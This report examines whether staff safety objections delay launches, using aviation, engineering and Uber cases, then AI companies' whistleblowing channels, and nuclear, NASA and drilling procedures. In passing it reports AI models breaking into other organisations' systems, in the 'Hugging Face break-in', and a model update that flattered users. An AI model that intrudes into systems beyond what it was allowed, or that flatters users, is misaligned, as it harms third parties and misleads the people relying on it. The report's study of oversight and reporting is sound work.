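Some people at Boeing came close to identifying the fault. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 others asked whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed these concerns or did too little about them. None of these people seems to have asked Boeing to delay the aircraft. They raised technical questions, which a colleague can answer with reassurance, so that nobody senior has to choose between safety and the schedule.

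Some engineers' proposal to add synthetic airspeed did reach senior managers. This system estimates a plane's speed from other instruments and might have helped pilots recognise a bad sensor. One engineer wrote in an internal complaint that managers heard the idea three times and rejected it because of its cost and the risk that pilots would need more training. The same engineer told a Senate committee that one manager had said, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The engineer is the only source for that remark, but emails from 2013 confirm the worry about training.

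Some of the employees who raised concerns checked designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and lets Boeing choose members of its own staff for this role. When Boeing surveyed staff in this role in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and four-fifths of that group had felt it more than once. Boeing also found that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

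The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't show how often anyone approved something they shouldn't have. But it is better evidence than most surveys of this kind, because Boeing ran it internally and had little reason to make itself look bad. When asked about the 39% at a congressional hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure. Both figures can be right, because employees can know how to complain and still be afraid to.

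Boeing paid these representatives, but they acted with the regulator's authority. Some could not communicate effectively with the FAA's specialists because they had to go through Boeing's managers, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020). The committee also documented four instances in which representatives failed to pass on important information, though not all of these instances broke FAA rules. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns within Boeing about the danger of repeated MCAS activation but never told the FAA.

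Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle, asked the company to halt production. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When they met, Pierson said that the military would halt production in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. At its peak the factory made 52 aircraft a month, and one estimate put the profit on each at $12 million to $15 million. At that rate, a two-week halt would have postponed roughly $290 million to $360 million in profit. Boeing continued production and Pierson retired early. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and to the whole board, which never replied.

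Pierson knew nothing about MCAS, and the committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either accident, though accounts often credit him with predicting the crashes. His warning is strong evidence of how Boeing treated a request to slow down, but much weaker evidence that slowing down would have saved lives.

### Uber: five days' notice

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an email about the company's self-driving cars. It went to the head of the programme, the vice president for software, and five other executives and lawyers, according to Gizmodo. Miller warned that the software was dangerous, that the backup drivers lacked proper training, and that Uber kept drivers who had repeatedly made serious mistakes, as Efrati reported in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. SiliconANGLE's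 *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Five days after the email, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Miller proposed a cheap and specific remedy, which was to put a second person back in each car. Uber had cut its crews from two to one less than five months before the crash, and the driver that night was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg, or at least told the driver to put the phone down. Of all the warnings described here, Miller's best matches the accident that followed.

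It is harder to say that the executives ignored Miller. Five days is a short time to respond to a long complaint, although they could have taken the cars off the road in an afternoon. Miller was about to leave for another job, which made it safer for him to be frank but meant he wouldn't be there the following week to ask what they had decided. Uber's self-driving unit in Tempe had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, so no one was specifically responsible for following up on his email.

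Uber halted its tests because the crash killed Herzberg, so by this report's definition Miller's objection didn't change the decision. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### What made the difference

| Case | Who could have stopped it | Who had to prove what | Evidence | Independence of the objector |
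|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's managers, or senior NASA managers who never heard the argument | Engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe | Worrying, with no flights near 26°F | Employees of a contractor whose customer wanted to launch |
| Citicorp Center | The bank | LeMessurier had to show that the tower was unsafe | A calculation that an outside expert confirmed, since disputed | High: he ran his own firm and was reporting his own mistake |
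| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's managers or the FAA | On paper, Boeing had to show that the design met the rules | Specific about the sensor, general about the factory | Boeing employees, some of them acting for the FAA |
| Uber | Uber's executives | Miller had to persuade them to change tests already under way | A count of damaged cars, but no deaths yet | An employee about to leave |

LeMessurier's case differs from the others in almost every column, so it can't show which condition mattered most. Miller had a count of accidents and an obvious remedy, and he was about to leave the company, so neither clear evidence nor independence was enough by itself. The most plausible explanation for LeMessurier's success is that the bank would have paid for a collapse and could fix the building without losing much business. Boeing and Uber would also have paid for an accident, but slowing down would have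 hurt their business immediately.

Hardy had promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch by repeating its objection. But the authority to stop the launch belonged to the company, and its managers used it on behalf of a business that depended on NASA. Once Lund withdrew his support, Boisjoly and Thompson had no way to keep the recommendation in place.

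NASA could stop a launch quite easily when nobody had to argue for stopping it. On the day of the teleconference, it had already called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds. It had launch rules for weather but none for the temperature of the joints, so the engineers had to argue for a new rule overnight.

All of these cases are famous because of how they ended. If Thiokol's managers had held firm and Challenger had flown safely on a warmer day, there would have been no inquiry, and some people at NASA would probably have remembered Boisjoly as the engineer who delayed a launch for nothing.

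### How far this applies to AI

Engineers in aviation and construction can often appeal to a standard that their employer didn't write, while an AI evaluator usually has only the company's own safety framework. But even an agreed standard may not settle a dispute. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, argued that nobody had qualified the boosters for use below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would stay warm for hours in extreme cold while the O-rings froze. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations.

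Thiokol's engineers could also recommend staying within the range of conditions they had already tried. AI companies can't follow that advice for long, because a new frontier model is meant to do things that earlier ones couldn't. The objection that a model falls outside the tried range would apply, in some sense, to every major launch, so an evaluator needs some further reason to think that this particular model is dangerous.

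Failure can also be harder to define with AI. A tower collapsing or a car hitting someone is clearly a failure. But when a chatbot flatters a vulnerable user, or gives a would-be poisoner a slightly better answer than a search engine would, reasonable people may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and they may never find out what happened afterwards. An engineer can't easily do what LeMessurier did and calculate how often a failure will occur without first defining it.

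A company can often withdraw software, as OpenAI did with an update that made its model flatter users, so AI managers have a better argument for launching than NASA had. But withdrawal doesn't guarantee a quick fix, even for ordinary software. After the second 737 MAX crash, optimists expected a simple fix to the plane's MCAS software to return it to service quickly. Investigators and engineers kept finding other problems, and airlines still could not fly the plane 18 months later.

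Uber's case is the closest of these to the conflicts at AI companies, because the testing itself was dangerous even before any launch. Miller wanted someone else watching the road while an unfinished system drove. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face break-in also wanted closer supervision of unfinished systems, and OpenAI, like Uber, continued its tests.

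## Do internal channels change launch decisions?

Robbie Miller sent his email about Uber's cars to seven people, none of whom had a clear duty to answer it. The large AI companies have more formal arrangements, including written policies, anonymous reporting lines and board committees. These make it more likely that somebody senior hears about a deadline conflict, but they do much less to delay the launch while that person considers it.

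### Five days to launch, thirty days for an update

In the earlier example, an evaluator's 15 days of biological tests had shrunk to five. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January recommends starting with ordinary conversation, in research meetings or launch discussions, because safety disputes take a lot of context to understand. Managers must listen and pass serious issues on promptly, but the evaluator's manager may also be the person who has promised to meet the launch date.

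If talking fails, the evaluator can go to the Compliance team directly or through its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI can ask follow-up questions through the line but says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter. In a small team, though, if only three evaluators know which tests the company cut, their manager can probably guess who complained.

The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report. For misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then assigns an investigator who has no conflict of interest, interviews the people involved and gives the reporter an update within 30 days. Compliance and subject experts review an "AI safety concern", but OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers may decide that the right people are already dealing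 with the matter, or send it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to say when the review is over but sets no deadline for finishing it.

A rushed launch could fall into either category, because the policy lists failure to comply with OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern and intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. An evaluator who reports that the company is skipping a required test will therefore probably get a review. To get an investigation, the evaluator may have to add that colleagues are skipping it on purpose, which is much harder to say.

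Even the faster procedure is too slow for a five-day schedule. If the evaluator files a report on Monday and the launch is on Friday, the acknowledgment should arrive by Wednesday, but the update could come almost four weeks after the launch.

The review is also meant only to find out whether the right decision-makers have enough information. That would have been valuable at NASA, where the officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch never heard the engineers' argument. It helps less when the person in charge knows which tests are missing and wants to launch anyway. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring in 2026 had already informed the people at the top, so a review of this kind could have found that the process had worked.

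| Who hears the concern at OpenAI | What they do with it | Can they stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Listens and escalates | The policy gives managers no such power |
| Compliance | Reviews it with experts and tells the reporter when the review ends | No |
| Safety Advisory Group | Weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation | No, but it can recommend more tests |
| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Makes the launch decision | Yes |
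| Board's safety committee | Oversees the decision | Yes, according to OpenAI |

Of the two parties on this route that can stop a launch, one runs the company and its schedule, and the other sees only what someone chooses to send it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy describes no appeal and no direct path to the board committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome.

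OpenAI forbids retaliation and tells staff they may go to a regulator without warning the company first, but staff may not believe it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group about the chilling effect of their October 2026 dismissal. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, because conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said the company had given him its reason only verbally.

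The public evidence doesn't show who is right. But the three wrote their letter after losing their jobs, and they addressed it to the final bodies in OpenAI's own reporting route.

### Anthropic's narrower line

According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its staff can report harmful uses of its services through an emergency system, make safety suggestions in a general forum, and report suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy through an anonymous channel. The company published its rules for handling those suspected violations in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that an outside supplier, NAVEX, provides the anonymous reporting tool and that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer's behaviour go to Anthropic's president.

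The Responsible Scaling Officer also shares the final launch decision with the chief executive, so an engineer who thinks a launch breaks the policy would be complaining to one of the two people who have approved it or are about to. The alternative recipient, president Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister, so she isn't very independent either.

One advantage of this arrangement is that Kaplan could act on a report the same afternoon, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team would have to persuade someone else. He would also understand the technical argument. But OpenAI's reports go to a team further removed from the people who want a launch. An engineer with a deadline conflict needs to report to someone who has both that distance and the power to stop a launch.

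The channel's scope is a bigger problem, because it covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and many deadline conflicts don't involve one. Suppose the policy requires an evaluation but doesn't say how long it must take, and an evaluator thinks five days is too short. The company would be following its policy, so the evaluator would have to raise the matter in the general forum or with a manager.

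### Good at taking reports

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, assessed how eight companies handle whistleblowing. At that point OpenAI had a public policy and Anthropic did not, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records. The Future of Life Institute scored each company against detailed criteria, apparently out of ten. DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged zero and Alibaba 0.5. The other five did better:

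| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report, and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| How the company investigates | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checking that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The top three companies do well at letting people report concerns but badly at handling the reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 8 on the criterion for protecting staff who report pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk, a situation very close to a deadline conflict. But none of the eight companies scored any points for acknowledging reports within seven days or for letting the reporter appeal.

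All four companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question about independence said their whistleblowing staff could investigate anyone, including senior managers, and hire outside experts without asking permission. That may be true in fraud cases, but it needn't help an evaluator who raises a safety concern. Under OpenAI's later policy, for example, such a concern doesn't normally lead to an investigation.

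OpenAI's current policy and Anthropic's published one are both newer than these scores. AIWI had criticised OpenAI's 2024 version, and it judged that the 2026 revision fully or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It credited OpenAI with promising replies within set times, though the policy lists those times only under misconduct. AIWI still couldn't tell how independent the Compliance team is from OpenAI's lawyers and executives.

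AIWI and more than 35 signatories have campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. By December 2025, two of the six companies in the campaign, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published at least part of a policy.

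A published policy doesn't show what happens to reports. AIWI's *AI Companies* found no major AI company that discloses how many reports it received and what it did about them. It is reasonable to ask for this, since 54% of the roughly 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has come closest, by giving METR some informal information about how much staff use its channel and promising to monitor and review how well its policy works.

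An AI company could largely show whether internal channels change launch decisions by publishing, each year, how many safety concerns it received, how many went to its Safety Advisory Group, and how many launches were delayed. A count of zero concerns would be hard to interpret, because the company might have no problems or its staff might be too nervous to report them. One AI employee told AIWI it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures for raising concerns.

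### Who is left to judge the concern?

The value of raising a concern about biological risk depends on how well the reader can assess it, so it matters who does the expert work. On 17 August 2026 Constantin, drawing on the Financial Times, described the disputed break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team. By this account, OpenAI shut the team down a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, divided its work by subject among senior people in other teams, and described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

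The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

In both accounts, different people now look after different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. That difference could affect an evaluator. If a model scores a little below the warning line in both biology and hacking, each specialist sees a pass. Someone has to read both results to notice that the model could help a person steal a dangerous sequence and then use it. Constantin thought that no single team could see all the dangers together any more. By OpenAI's account, Jain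 can, if the people below her pass on results that fell below the warning line.

The change might also have helped. A biology evaluator may have more success raising a concern with a boss who knows biology than with a general safety team. Neither side has produced a case in which the new arrangement kept a concern from reaching decision-makers or helped one reach them.

### Launches that moved

AI companies do delay and limit launches on safety grounds, but cases where they did so because an employee objected are much harder to find.

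The best candidate for a launch decision changed by internal objections is GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release after its researchers raised safety concerns. But it is unclear what OpenAI had planned before they spoke, or which route they used to raise their concerns. If executives were about to launch, the researchers changed a major decision. If executives already had doubts, after a summer in which the company's models had broken into other people's systems, the researchers may have confirmed them. OpenAI probably also knew by then that The New York Times was about to report the ignored warnings, since its spokesman had answered the newspaper's questions.

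OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model is a clearer example of a delay, but less useful as an example of an objection. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, so the company can't withdraw it later. In June 2025, Sam Altman postponed the launch until later that summer because researchers had made an unexpected advance, which was unrelated to safety. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. Before the release, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these stayed below its threshold for high risk.

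Altman didn't name anyone who objected to the launch. Evaluators may have told him they needed three weeks, or he may have decided on his own to wait because the launch couldn't be reversed. OpenAI also had less noble reasons to wait. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model on the day of the second postponement, and the OpenAI vice president in charge said his team wanted a model it could be proud of in every respect, which covers more than safety.

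Companies often delay launches for more than one reason. When OpenAI delayed its advanced voice feature by a month in June 2024, it said that the model had to get better at refusing certain content and that its computers had to be ready for millions of users. An engineer who had asked for that delay on safety grounds would have got it, but perhaps only because the computers weren't ready.

Sometimes a rule changes a launch without anyone having to win an argument. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons. Its evaluators had not been able to establish whether the model needed them, and under the company's policy that uncertainty was reason enough to add them. This suggests that an engineer's best chance of changing a launch may come a year earlier, when the company is writing the rule.

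The company can also rewrite its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped a line saying it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The practical change may be small, because the old rule measured risk after safeguards and the new one still requires safeguards for dangerous models. Some experts praised the new version for its clearer categories. But an evaluator who could once have cited the old line to say that a launch was forbidden now has to argue about whether the safeguards are good enough.

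### Two million reports

Companies outside AI have used internal reporting lines for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. In the largest study, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to AIWI, they found that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and paid less in both. Many managers would expect the opposite, since a large number of complaints looks like a sign of trouble.

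Internal reports may reduce fines by letting a company fix a problem, such as a false invoice, before a regulator has to. But a company with honest managers may get more reports because its staff trust it, and fewer fines because of that same honesty. In that case, a dishonest company could install the same hotline and gain nothing. Stubben and Welch compared companies whose staff used their hotlines to different degrees. They didn't assign hotlines at random, so their study can't fully separate these explanations.

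The study also measured something different from a deadline conflict. A false invoice breaks a rule, and few people at the company will defend it once it comes to light. But an evaluator who wants two more weeks is disagreeing with colleagues about a risk, and those colleagues may be right. The study is decent evidence that companies that listen to staff tend to have fewer legal problems, but weak evidence that an AI company with a busier reporting line would launch fewer unsafe models.

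### A written answer at the nuclear regulator

Other industries have built procedures for honest technical disagreement, and these fit an evaluator's problem better than a fraud hotline does.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency decision. A small panel reviews it, with one member drawn from names the employee proposes. A senior manager must then issue a written decision. The employee can appeal to the top of the agency and ask the agency to publish the file.

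Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and that the reactors should be shut down until the owner proved them safe. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014, more than a year after he filed, with the reactors running the whole time. He got a hearing and reasons that outsiders could check, but the burden of proof stayed on him rather than the owner.

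The agency has another procedure that suits a launch better. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to endorse it and attach the reasons, and the manager responsible has to address them before issuing the document. If an AI company did the same, the evaluator's list of tests that nobody ran would reach the chief executive attached to the report, with a reply from whoever wanted to go ahead. This would take an hour or two of a manager's time. The procedure would also have brought Roger Boisjoly's objection to NASA's senior managers on the night before the Challenger launch.

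### NASA's second attempt

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the request. The investigating board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and exceptions to the safety rules. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and approve any exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

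This is the clearest definition of independence in any of these industries. The people who approve or reject exceptions can be insiders, as long as none of them gains from keeping the launch date.

NASA set up a version of this authority and gave it a serious test in July 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait at the space station for rescue, and that a long delay would leave less time for the remaining flights and create worse schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew could take refuge at the station and didn't take their objection further. Discovery flew and returned safely.

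The safe return doesn't prove Griffin right, any more than Challenger's earlier flights proved the O-rings safe. But the decision was made differently than in 1986. The objection reached Griffin intact, from people whose jobs didn't depend on the launch, and he had to explain publicly, under his own name, why he overruled it. An engineer at an AI company could have an objection handled the same way and still be overruled.

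### Stopping the work first

On many building sites, oil platforms and factory floors, a worker can halt a job and argue about it afterwards. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that stage, the line stops. OpenAI's rule for monitoring alerts is similar, except that software raises the alert. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can explain the alert within 30 minutes.

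US rules for offshore drilling require operators to let anyone on a platform stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of punishment. Work restarts only when the person with final authority on the platform decides that the danger has passed. Giving a manager control of the restart limits how much a mistaken stop can cost the company.

These rules don't help people who fail to see the danger. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had stop-work authority when the rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. That evening they had run a pressure test on the well and got an alarming result. They accepted a wrong explanation for it, and the people in charge convinced themselves that the job was safe, so nobody stopped it.

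Most deadline conflicts also involve no immediate danger. Gas in a well is dangerous within minutes, while a poorly tested model may be harmless or may do damage months after release. The evaluator who had five days could not have invoked a rule that covered only immediate danger, but a rule that covered any doubt could stop every launch.

### What a useful channel would need

Concerns have to be heard by someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. OpenAI's Compliance team partly meets this condition, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't. But independence alone achieves little. The nuclear panel was fairly independent, yet Peck waited more than a year for a final answer while the reactors ran.

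The company also has to answer the evaluator's objection in writing before it launches. This is the easiest improvement to make. The manager has to explain why the missing tests don't matter, and investigators can find that explanation later if the tests turn out to matter. A manager who has no good reply may prefer to delay the launch. Some objections are wrong, so it is also a success when a manager's reply convinces the evaluator.

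The authority to stop a launch makes the most difference when time is short, because otherwise the launch goes ahead by default while people are still discussing the concern. It is also the most expensive feature. In the earlier illustration, a justified two-week delay brought a net gain of $37 million, and each day of delay cost the company $4.5 million. If any evaluator could hold a launch for two days while an independent group decided whether to extend the hold, each false alarm would cost $9 million, and the gain from one justified delay would cover at most four of them. If only one concern in ten were serious, as in another of the earlier examples, the two-day holds would cost more than they saved overall.

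The calculation is more favorable to letting evaluators hold a launch if the hold lasts a few hours, if two evaluators must agree to it, if the possible accident is worse than the one in the example, or if evaluators finish early enough that a hold doesn't move the launch date. The figures are invented, but they show why executives resist granting this power and why a company that grants it should make the hold short. They don't justify giving evaluators no power at all, as the published policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic do.

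### Six companies and a New Year's Eve deadline

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its message as "police yourselves".

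The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

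An internal team could be independent of the schedule if it reported to the board and the board set its budget. But the dated commitments don't rule out a team that reports to the executive responsible for the launch date. OpenAI already has people who monitor model safety, so this promise may change very little there. Nvidia and SpaceX might have to change more.

The auditor looks more promising. An outsider doesn't hold unvested shares and doesn't have to work next week with the people who want to launch. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit that ends in June can't delay a launch in February. Auditors also depend on staff to tell them where to look. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and he says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three dismissals involved repeated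 violations, and mishandled information that went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Whichever account is right, the next employee an auditor asks for a candid opinion will probably know about the dismissals.

None of the dated commitments gives the team or the auditor the power to stop a launch, and none requires a company to answer an engineer's objection before going ahead. The board committee is the only listed body that might be able to stop a launch and require an answer. But the companies only aim to hold its first meeting, and its task is to review compliance, which it could do without examining any launch beforehand.

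## Do professional codes or licensing change what engineers decide?

A civil engineer who thinks a bridge design is unsafe can refuse to approve the plans, and can tell the employer that approving them might end the engineer's career. Engineers at AI companies can quote professional codes to a manager, but they can't make that argument, because they don't need a licence to build or test a model and so can't lose one.

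### What the codes require

Two of the best-known codes come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing, and IEEE, the world's largest professional society for engineers. ACM's 2018 code requires members to report signs that a system could cause harm. If their leaders don't act, members may need to blow the whistle, but they should first assess the situation carefully because a misguided report can also do harm. IEEE members promise to put public safety first and to disclose dangers promptly.

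Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) highlights the ACM code's call for "extraordinary" care over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code requires its makers either to keep reassessing them while people use it or not to release it. The evaluator who had five days to run 15 days of tests could quote this passage to a manager. But the manager could answer that the company will monitor the model after launch, which the same passage seems to allow.

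Neither society has much power over someone who ignores its code. The chair of ACM's ethics committee can decline a complaint, for example because another organisation has a bigger stake in the dispute. The preliminary inquiry can take six months. If the case goes to ACM's full council, three-quarters of its members must vote for a penalty, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion. Don Gotterbarn, who helped write the 2018 code, told Xconomy that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous version, but "It didn't happen a lot." He said the aim now was to talk to people and companies about repairing the harm.

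IEEE can reprimand, suspend or expel a member if two-thirds of a hearing board and then two-thirds of IEEE's directors agree (IEEE, 2022). But an expelled member can keep working, and many engineers never join either society.

IEEE also has a reporting line, but it excludes deadline conflicts. According to IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*, the society doesn't examine matters that involve members' employers, or "potential, hypothetical, or future issues". An employer's plan to launch a half-tested model on Friday falls under both exclusions.

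### Eleven dilemmas

A code could still influence engineers without enforcement if reading it changed what they thought was right. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked everyone to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

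Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could either copy code to a personal drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how either the students or the professionals answered any of the dilemmas.

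The experiment is good evidence that a quick look at a code doesn't greatly change what people say they would do, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. In the dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, probably the closest to a deadline conflict, 74% of the people who saw the code chose one of the two actions, and 62% of the others chose that same action. That gap could easily be chance. But the groups had only 78 and 90 people, and a study would need about 225 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The comparison group had also just read about the company's strong ethical standards, which may have had some of the same effect as the code.

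The study partly repeated one from 1998, in which Cleek and Leonard gave similar dilemmas to business students and also found no effect. But the research as a whole is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six other studies, from outside software development, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

People may learn more from a real scandal than from a list of principles. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars had software that detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, and the other students were significantly more willing. Knowing how the scandal ended may have made those 19 more careful, or students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

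The participants also answered the questionnaire alone, with no manager who wanted a different answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether a code helps people who already know what is right to say so. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* quotes a young programmer who commented after the ACM code came out, "Now I know what to tell my boss." Citing the code would help more if the boss had heard of it, but only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment knew that ACM had one. Quoting a code can also backfire, as the engineer at the aid organisation found.

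### Three engineers and an automatic train

A professional society can do more for an engineer than publish principles. The best-known attempt began with the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), around San Francisco. In the early 1970s, BART was almost three years late and preparing to open with computer-controlled trains. Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* tells the story of three BART engineers who thought the control system wasn't ready.

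Hjortsvang predicted that once the whole system was running, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. He sent his superiors five written warnings, starting in 1969 or earlier, and got no significant response. Blankenzee's superiors warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder objected to how BART and its contractors supervised testing, and to opening dates he considered unrealistic.

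Late in 1971 the three engineers went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who later took the dispute to the press. In February 1972 the board voted by a large majority to support the managers, who then worked out which employees had talked to Helix. On 3 March the managers told the three to resign or be fired. The engineers refused to resign, and BART fired them without giving written reasons.

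Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers, which investigated and concluded that the three had acted in the public interest. The state legislature used the society's report as the starting point for its own inquiry. That inquiry and several other studies broadly confirmed what the engineers had said, as did an accident on 2 October 1972, three weeks after the first section opened. The control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several passengers.

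The society therefore had some influence on the railway, though it couldn't save anyone's job. By 1973 BART was relying on traditional methods for final control of its trains, and it eventually spent millions of dollars more on the automatic system. These safeguards came after the opening, and the accident would have been a reason to add them even if the three engineers had kept quiet, so it is hard to say how much their objection contributed.

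In January 1975, IEEE sent the court a brief supporting the engineers, who had sued BART for $885,000. IEEE asked the court to rule that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten duty to protect public safety, so that an employer who fires an engineer for fulfilling that duty breaks the contract. IEEE didn't argue about the facts of the case.

BART soon offered the three a settlement, reportedly $75,000 in total, and they accepted. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they weren't behind Helix's intervention. The timing suggests that the brief helped, although Unger, who makes that connection, had campaigned for IEEE to intervene. The case never went to trial, so the court never ruled on whether the duty existed.

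### An ethics hotline that lasted a year

In 1978 IEEE set up a committee to discipline members who broke its code and to support members whose employers punished them for following it. That year the committee supported Virginia Edgerton, an engineer who had lost her job after raising problems with New York City's emergency call system, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. The committee did very little over the next 18 years. Few members knew that it could help them, and Unger, who later chaired IEEE's ethics committee, recalls that it used its disciplinary powers once in that time.

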